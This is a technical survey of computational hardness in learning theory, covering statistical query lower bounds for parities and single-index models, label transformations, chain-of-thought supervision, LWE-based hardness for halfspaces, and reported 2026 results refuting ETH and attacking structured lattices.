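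Later work brought the proofs closer to the SQ limit. Barak and colleagues had proved that about n^(k+1) examples suffice for two-layer networks. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 30 and k = 4, ignoring constants, that is 27,000 examples instead of 24 million. The method moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, or leaves it unchanged if the gradient is too small. Each example supplies n gradient coordinates per hidden unit, so for fixed k the total number of queries is about n^k, which matches the lower bound. However, the designer has to know k, because the activation function is z^k.

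A wider network can make up for less precise gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives two designs that can identify any parity of k bits from a single gradient. One has on the order of n^(k−1) hidden units and tolerates a fixed error in each gradient coordinate. The other has one neuron, but the error must be smaller than a gap like the one above. For n = 100 and k = 4, the first needs roughly a million hidden units, and the second needs gradients accurate to about 0.001. In both cases, the number of gradient coordinates divided by the squared error is about 10^8, or n^k. This is the same trade-off between queries and tolerance as in the SQ lower bound.

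Gaussian elimination is far faster than any of these methods when the labels are clean. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm for noisy labels has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Neural networks are therefore not far behind the best known methods on noisy sparse parities.

### What squared loss leaves out

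For a network f with squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient is

(f(x) − y) × ∇f(x).

The gradient combines f(x)∇f(x) and y∇f(x). Only the second involves the label, and it is a correlational query. A single pass over the data with this loss therefore uses only correlational queries, except that its errors are random rather than adversarial.

As explained earlier, this restriction costs nothing when labels are ±1 and the input distribution is known. But real-valued labels can contain information that correlational queries miss. Suppose x is Gaussian in d dimensions and

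y = He₃(w·x), where He₃(z) = z³ − 3z

and w is a hidden direction of length 1. Labels like this, which depend on the input only through one direction, form a single-index model. The average of yx is (3 − 3)w = 0, because z⁴ averages 3 and z² averages 1. In fact, y is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree 1 or 2 in the inputs.

Degree 3 gives a signal, but it is very weak at first. If the learner's current guess is u, the correlation between y and He₃(u·x) is 6(u·w)³. In 10,000 dimensions, a random u has an inner product of about 0.01 with w, so the correlation is only about 0.000006. The gradient's component along w is of order (u·w)², or 1/d. The sampling error is about 1/√N, so reducing it to 1/d takes about d² examples.

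Squaring the labels makes the problem much easier. The average of y²(v·x)² is 42 when v = w and 6 when v is perpendicular to w. The direction w is therefore the leading eigenvector of the average of y²xxᵀ, and a learner can find it from roughly d examples.

The information exponent is the lowest degree, from 1 up, at which some polynomial in w·x correlates with the label. It is 3 for y and 2 for y². Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For He₃ it is 1, which the learner can achieve by using only extreme labels. |y| exceeds 2 exactly when |w·x| does, and y then has the same sign as w·x. If the learner replaces these labels with their signs and all others with 0, the average of the new label times x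 is about 0.11w, which points along the hidden direction.

The examples needed for He₃, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are:

| Method | Formula | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with squared loss | d² | 100 million |
| Best correlational method | d^1.5 | 1 million |
| Transformed labels | d | 10,000 |

For an information exponent p above 2, the first two rows become d^(p−1) and d^(p/2). *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) attributes the second rate to gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss, and notes that this rate matches the lower bound for correlational queries. Damian and colleagues prove that an algorithm making polynomially many general queries needs answers as accurate as estimates from about d^(k/2) examples, where k is the generative exponent. They also give an efficient algorithm that needs at most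 about d^(k/2) examples, or d if that is larger. Exhaustive search needs only about d examples, which is fewer than the bound for general queries when k is above 2.

Polynomials never produce such a gap. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a generative exponent of 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. Other functions can produce a gap. For example, z²e^(−z²) has generative exponent 4, so SQ algorithms need about d² examples to find its direction.

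### Noise in the labels

The definitions of both exponents allow for noisy labels. Adding independent mean-zero noise to He₃ increases the average of y²xxᵀ by the same amount in every direction, so the difference of 36 between w and the other directions remains. Sometimes the signal is visible only after the label is transformed. If y is w·x multiplied by independent Gaussian noise, its average is 0 at every input, so correlational queries give no information about w. But the average of y² at each input is (w·x)², so the generative exponent is 2.

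*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that large gaps can appear at high noise levels even when the generative exponent suggests that learning should be easy. These gaps depend partly on the symmetry of the target function, particularly whether the function is even.

For ±1 labels the two exponents are equal, so transformations do not help with the classification problems in earlier sections. In the agnostic example where an adversary reverses about 30% of the labels and all correlations up to degree 4 are zero, both exponents are 5. An efficient SQ algorithm must use about d^2.5 examples to find the direction, or 10 billion in 10,000 dimensions.

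### Using each example twice

Gradient descent can also transform labels without a change of loss function. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that taking two steps on the same batch overcomes the limit set by the information exponent. To see how, take a single neuron σ(u·x) with loss −yσ(u·x). A first step with learning rate η adds ηyσ′(u·x)x to u. On the same example, u·x then increases by η‖x‖²yσ′(u·x), where ‖x‖² is about d. The second gradient step is therefore in the direction

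yσ′(u·x + ηd yσ′(u·x)) x ≈ [yσ′(u·x) + ηd y²σ′(u·x)σ″(u·x)] x,

plus terms with higher powers of y. The first step has put the label inside the neuron, and the second multiplies it by the label again.

The y² term is useful only if ηd is large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculate how the number of examples depends on the learning rate. They also propose a variant that updates the output weight first and then uses the new value to update u on the same example, which again produces a y² term. For He₃, this variant needs about

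min(d², d/η²)

examples, where η is the learning rate for the output weight. With d = 10,000, that is 10,000 examples at η = 1, a million at η = 0.1 and 100 million at η = 0.01, where the advantage over a single pass disappears. Their simulation in 50 dimensions showed the same two regimes, and the theorem allows symmetric noise in the labels.

Tsiolis and colleagues suggest that the learning rate determines which kinds of query training can use. This may explain why, when the steps are infinitesimally small, the best guarantees known for full-batch training with squared loss still depend on the information exponent, even though such training reuses every example at every step.

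Reusing examples does not bring gradient descent below the statistical query lower bound. For generative exponents k of 2 or more, taking two gradient steps on each example requires about d^(k−1) examples, while the bound is d^(k/2). At k = 4, gradient descent needs about d³ examples and the bound is d².

### Supervising the intermediate steps

Parities with many hidden bits become easy for gradient methods if the training data include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a one-layer transformer that can output intermediate values before its final answer. They pair up the k hidden bits, take the parity of each pair, then pair up the results, and so on until one value remains. For k = 32, this takes 31 pairwise parities. The training loss includes the error on each of them, and the network receives the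 correct earlier values while it learns each one, a technique called teacher forcing.

Training then only has to identify which two earlier values each step combines. The gradient contains averages of the product of a step's result and two earlier values. With ±1 values, this product is always 1 for the correct pair, while for other pairs its average over N examples is typically about 1/√N in size. Kim and Suzuki prove that for inputs of d bits, a single gradient step on slightly more than d² examples is enough.

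They tested this on 64-bit inputs with 8, 16 or 32 hidden bits, using full-batch gradient descent on 100,000 examples. With 32 hidden bits, a network trained only on final labels made no progress, but one trained with supervised steps and teacher forcing learned the parity. Supervised steps alone were not enough, because mistakes in early steps caused mistakes in later ones. Training succeeded without teacher forcing when a consistency check switched off later steps until the earlier ones worked.

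The SQ bound still holds, because the learner now has different data. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 of 64 bits, and an SQ algorithm with tolerance 0.01 needs at least 9 × 10^13 queries if it has only the final labels. If the data also include the intermediate values, the algorithm can query the correlation between each intermediate value and every product of two earlier values. The answer is close to 1 for the correct pair and close to 0 for all others, and there are fewer than 140,000 combinations to check. Whoever supplies the intermediate labels must already know which 32 bits were chosen, and the learner gets that information from the labels.

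The individual steps must also be easy to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of parities in which nearly every step combines three values. Standard networks probably need on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps to learn a parity of k bits, so learning each three-value step would still take about d² gradient steps. The number of intermediate labels needed is also unclear. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved an exponential advantage for recurrent networks when the number of supervised steps is proportional to d, but left open whether a constant number could give a similar gain.

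## Do other kinds of hardness evidence agree?

For halfspaces with noisy labels, cryptographic hardness results give nearly the same limits as statistical query (SQ) lower bounds. SQ bounds need no unproved assumption, but they cover only one kind of algorithm. The cryptographic results assume that a particular problem is hard and use a reduction, a procedure that turns instances of that problem into learning problems, so that a good learner would also solve the hard problem. If the assumption holds, their limits apply to every efficient algorithm, including methods such as lattice basis reduction, which can beat SQ bounds. New algorithms in late 2026 refuted one well-known hardness assumption and weakened others, but not the ones behind these results.

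### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number q when each equation is slightly wrong. The secret s is a list of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a random list x and the value

y = x·s + z (modulo q),

where z is a small random error. Suppose q = 97, s = (12, 30) and x = (5, 44). Then x·s = 1,380, which is 22 modulo 97, and an error of −1 gives y = 21. With no errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from n independent equations. But elimination multiplies equations by numbers as large as q, so small errors soon grow to fill the whole range from 0 to 96. In the decision version of LWE, the task is only to distinguish such examples from pairs in which y is random and unrelated to x.

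*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* assumes that, for every constant β below 1, no algorithm can solve the decision version of learning with errors (LWE) in time 2^O(n^β), even with 2^O(n^β) examples. Here n is the dimension, the modulus q is at most a fixed power of n, and the errors are of size about √n.

Part of the support for this assumption is a reduction by Oded Regev that turns any efficient LWE algorithm into an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice. The fastest known algorithm for that problem takes time 2^O(n).

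### From LWE to halfspaces with Massart noise

The hard data for SQ algorithms consist of bands along a secret direction. The 2022 reduction produces nearly the same data from LWE examples, without access to the secret. It first uses known techniques to transform the problem so that y and the coordinates of x are real numbers between 0 and 1, arithmetic is modulo 1, and every entry of s is +1 or −1.

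Next, the reduction moves the inputs onto evenly spaced slices. For example, if s = (+1, −1) and x = (0.7, 0.4), then y = 0.3, ignoring the error. For a spacing of 0.5, the reduction multiplies x by 0.5 to get (0.35, 0.2) and then adds a random multiple of 0.5 to each coordinate, with points near the origin more likely, as in a Gaussian. One possible result is x′ = (−0.65, 0.7), whose inner product with s is −1.35, which is 0.15 more than a multiple of 0.5. The same is true of every other possible result, because adding multiples of 0.5 to the coordinates changes the inner product by a multiple of 0.5.

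If the reduction keeps only examples with y close to 0.3, all the new inputs lie near the same set of slices. If y were independent of x, selecting on y would give no information about x, and with a fine enough spacing the new inputs would look like an ordinary Gaussian.

The reduction labels an example positive with probability 1 − η and negative otherwise, and it selects different values of y for the two labels. With LWE pairs, the two labels fall into different bands, except far from the center. As in the SQ construction, adding products of the coordinates lets a halfspace separate the two labels with very few mistakes. With random pairs, the labels are almost independent of the inputs, so no hypothesis has error much below η. A learner whose error is well below η whenever OPT is tiny would therefore distinguish LWE pairs from random ones.

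The errors in LWE blur the edges of the bands. Where a positive and a negative band overlap, there would be a thin region where both labels are equally likely, and Massart noise with a cap below 1/2 does not allow this. The reduction avoids the problem by cutting gaps in the negative bands to make room for the blurred edges of the positive ones.

Under the LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for learning N-dimensional halfspaces, proper or improper, can guarantee error below some constant multiple of η. This holds for small constant η even when OPT is 2^(−log^(1−ζ) N), for any constant ζ > 0.

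The reduction needs such a strong assumption because the products of coordinates make N very large. In one version, the products go up to a degree proportional to n^0.8, so log N is about n^0.8 × log n. A learner that takes N³ steps then takes 2^O(n^0.8 log n) steps. This is superpolynomial in n, so it would not contradict the assumption that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm. But for large enough n it is below 2^(n^0.9), and the stronger assumption rules out algorithms that run in that time.

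The SQ bound of Nasser and Tiegel is slightly sharper than the cryptographic result, since it rules out any error noticeably below η. The cryptographic result loses a constant factor because its bands are modeled on the earlier ones of Diakonikolas and Kane, which also lose one. The 2022 paper left open whether a reduction from LWE could reach η exactly.

Neither approach shows that learning takes exponential time. Trying every possible secret solves LWE in time 2^O(n log n), which in the version above is at most about N^((log N)^0.25). Even the strongest possible LWE assumption could therefore give only a bound of this form, which is superpolynomial but far below exponential. The SQ bounds for Massart noise have the same form.

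LWE also supports other SQ lower bounds. The 2022 paper cites two reductions, from LWE and from a continuous version of it, showing that mixtures of Gaussians are hard to learn. Another 2022 paper, Tiegel's *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, shows that agnostic learners of halfspaces cannot efficiently do better than guessing if a standard lattice problem is hard in the worst case.

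### Random formulas and sum-of-squares

Daniely had already reached a similar conclusion for agnostic learning from a different assumption. An XOR formula is a list of equations, each specifying whether the sum of k chosen bits is odd or even. If a coin flip decides odd or even for each equation, and there are many more equations than bits, every assignment satisfies only about half of the equations. Strongly refuting such a formula means proving that no assignment satisfies much more than half. Known methods need about n^(k/2) equations to do this, where n is the number of bits, and Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can do it with far fewer.

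The reduction treats each equation as an example, with the chosen bits as the input and "odd" or "even" as the label. Daniely encodes the inputs so that if some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations, some halfspace predicts nearly all the labels. A learner that beats guessing whenever a good halfspace exists would therefore distinguish such systems of equations from random ones. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish them, no efficient learner can beat guessing in this setting. Daniely proved the same limit for SQ algorithms without any assumption.

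Assumptions about random formulas may also give lower bounds that are weaker than the truth. *On Learning vs. Refutation* points out that, for a related result on learning DNF formulas, even the strongest plausible conjecture about refuting random k-SAT formulas gives only a quasipolynomial lower bound (the exponent is a power of log n). The best known algorithm for learning DNF formulas takes time exp(Õ(n^(1/3))).

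A third kind of evidence comes from the sum-of-squares hierarchy, whose relaxations become more powerful but take more computation as their degree rises. For the hidden-direction problem, the task is to prove that a purely Gaussian sample contains no direction along which the data follow the non-Gaussian distribution A. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* that, under mild conditions, relaxations of degree up to about √log d fail at this task if A matches k Gaussian moments and there are noticeably fewer than d^((k+1)/2) examples. The SQ bound has the same exponent.

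This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because SQ algorithms, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares can all fail on the same easy problem. One example is separating clusters that have zero width, which lattice basis reduction can do. The LWE-based results do not have this weakness, because the errors in their hard data blur the slices by an amount that shrinks only polynomially with n, which is too much for lattice basis reduction.

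### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, new algorithms disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind hundreds of lower bounds in computer science. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true/false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each an OR of up to three variables or their negations. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. ETH stated that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time 2^(εn).

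OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents Anthropic's version, whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is still 75% of n when n = 2^64. The algorithms have no practical use at present. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its faster algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

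Some lower bounds in learning theory did depend on ETH. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes one by Koch, Strassle and Tan. It states that no algorithm that outputs a DNF formula can learn DNF formulas or decision trees of size s with n variables from arbitrary input distributions in time n^Õ(log log s). The proof assumed that even randomized algorithms cannot solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, and the new deterministic algorithms refute that version of ETH too. The refutation does not give a faster learning algorithm, so the lower bound may still be true, but this proof no longer supports it.

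Many ETH-based results still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this claim, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For example, if a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size L = s², ETH ruled out time 2^o(√L), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out time 2^O(L^(1/2−ε)).

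However, the older hypothesis does not distinguish between running times whose exponents differ only by logarithmic factors. Lower bounds only slightly above polynomial time, such as the one for DNF formulas, therefore need a separate check. Brunner and colleagues cite a note by Xiaoyu Li on what the refutation means for learning theory. Li proposes a finer family of hypotheses, each of which fixes a constant c and holds that no randomized algorithm can decide in time 2^(L/(log L)^c) whether a formula of length L is satisfiable. The new algorithms refute the hypotheses with c below 1/2 but not those with larger c.

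None of this affects SQ lower bounds, which would hold even if P = NP. The NP-hardness results on finding the best-fitting halfspace also still stand, since the new algorithms are far from polynomial time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists ETH with two other widely used conjectures that were refuted within a few weeks, and argues that this underlines the importance of unconditional lower bounds.

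### Does the LWE assumption survive?

The LWE assumption behind the Massart result is closer to the Satisfiability Hypothesis than to ETH. It rules out running times of 2^O(n^β) for constants β below 1, but it allows exponents only a logarithmic factor smaller than n. An LWE algorithm as fast as the new 3-SAT algorithms would therefore not contradict the assumption.

Translating LWE into 3-SAT doesn't seem to be an easy way to get such an algorithm either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms no longer run in subexponential time in n if the translation uses on the order of n log n variables. Writing the LWE secret in binary already takes that many when q is a fixed power of n.

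Special cases of LWE are more vulnerable. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with extensive prompting from Smart, combines the ETH algorithms with a compact encoding of Ring-LWE, a version of LWE with extra algebraic structure. The attack takes subexponential time if the secrets consist of zeros and ones, the errors are drawn from W consecutive integers, and log W grows more slowly than √log n. The errors in the LWE assumption are of size about √n, so log W would be about half of log n, which is too large for this result to apply. According to the text, the 3-SAT algorithms also only start to help at astronomical sizes.

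Other researchers have attacked LWE directly. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary LWE, without extra structure, that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) and needs only slightly more than n examples. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) proves a similar result by another method.

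Lin and Vasudevan's algorithm is related to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm for noisy parities. It looks for small whole-number weights that make a weighted sum of the lists x nearly cancel. The same weighted sum of the values y then depends only weakly on the secret and contains a moderate combined error. The algorithm turns each weighted sum of y values into a point on a circle and adds the points as vectors. If y is random, the sum of N points has length about √N. If the examples come from LWE, the points lie slightly more toward one side of the circle, and the sum is much longer. With a trillion combinations, the length is about a million in the random case, and the algorithm reports LWE if the length exceeds about a billion.

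These algorithms do not refute the assumption. First, they need smaller errors or a larger modulus than the assumption has. When the modulus q is a fixed power of n, both require errors smaller than every fixed power of n, whereas the assumption has errors of size √n. Hu's algorithm can also handle errors of that size, but only if the modulus grows faster than every power of n. Second, n/ln ln n eventually exceeds n^β for every β below 1. At n = 10^12, for example, n/ln ln n is about 3 × 10^11, while n^0.9 is about 6 × 10^10.

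The assumption depends on the size of the errors. Lin and Vasudevan cite an earlier method by Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge that solves LWE in polynomial time, using on the order of n² examples, when every error is 0 or 1 and q is a prime of polynomial size.

### Quantum attacks on structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice problems, including a fast quantum algorithm for some problems that underlie new encryption standards. The affected problems have extra structure. In ordinary LWE, every equation has its own random list x. In Ring-LWE, one list produces n equations through a fixed pattern. For example, (a, b, c, d) also gives (−d, a, b, c), (−c, −d, a, b) and (−b, −c, −d, a). This pattern makes encryption faster and keys shorter. Module-LWE combines k such blocks, where k is called the rank. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's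 lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones.

For a fixed rank, the new quantum algorithm takes time n^O(log n), far below 2^(n^β) for any fixed β > 0, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The attack still can't break the current standards in practice. The review group estimated that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break.

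The hardness results for noisy labels use ordinary LWE, where the lists x are independent, so the new algorithm does not apply to them. The review group reports that Anthropic says it found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices. The group regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure, because Anthropic's other findings also strengthen the theory behind those systems. But a failed search does not prove that no better attack exists, and the group did not report a search of its own.

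A future quantum attack on ordinary LWE would weaken the case for the assumption without necessarily refuting it. Regev's reduction supports the hardness of LWE only if the general lattice problem is hard for quantum computers. If that problem turned out to be easy for them, the reduction would no longer support the assumption. LWE could still be hard for classical computers, in which case the learning results would still apply to classical learning algorithms.

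On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the methods. They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which include systems based on Module-LWE.
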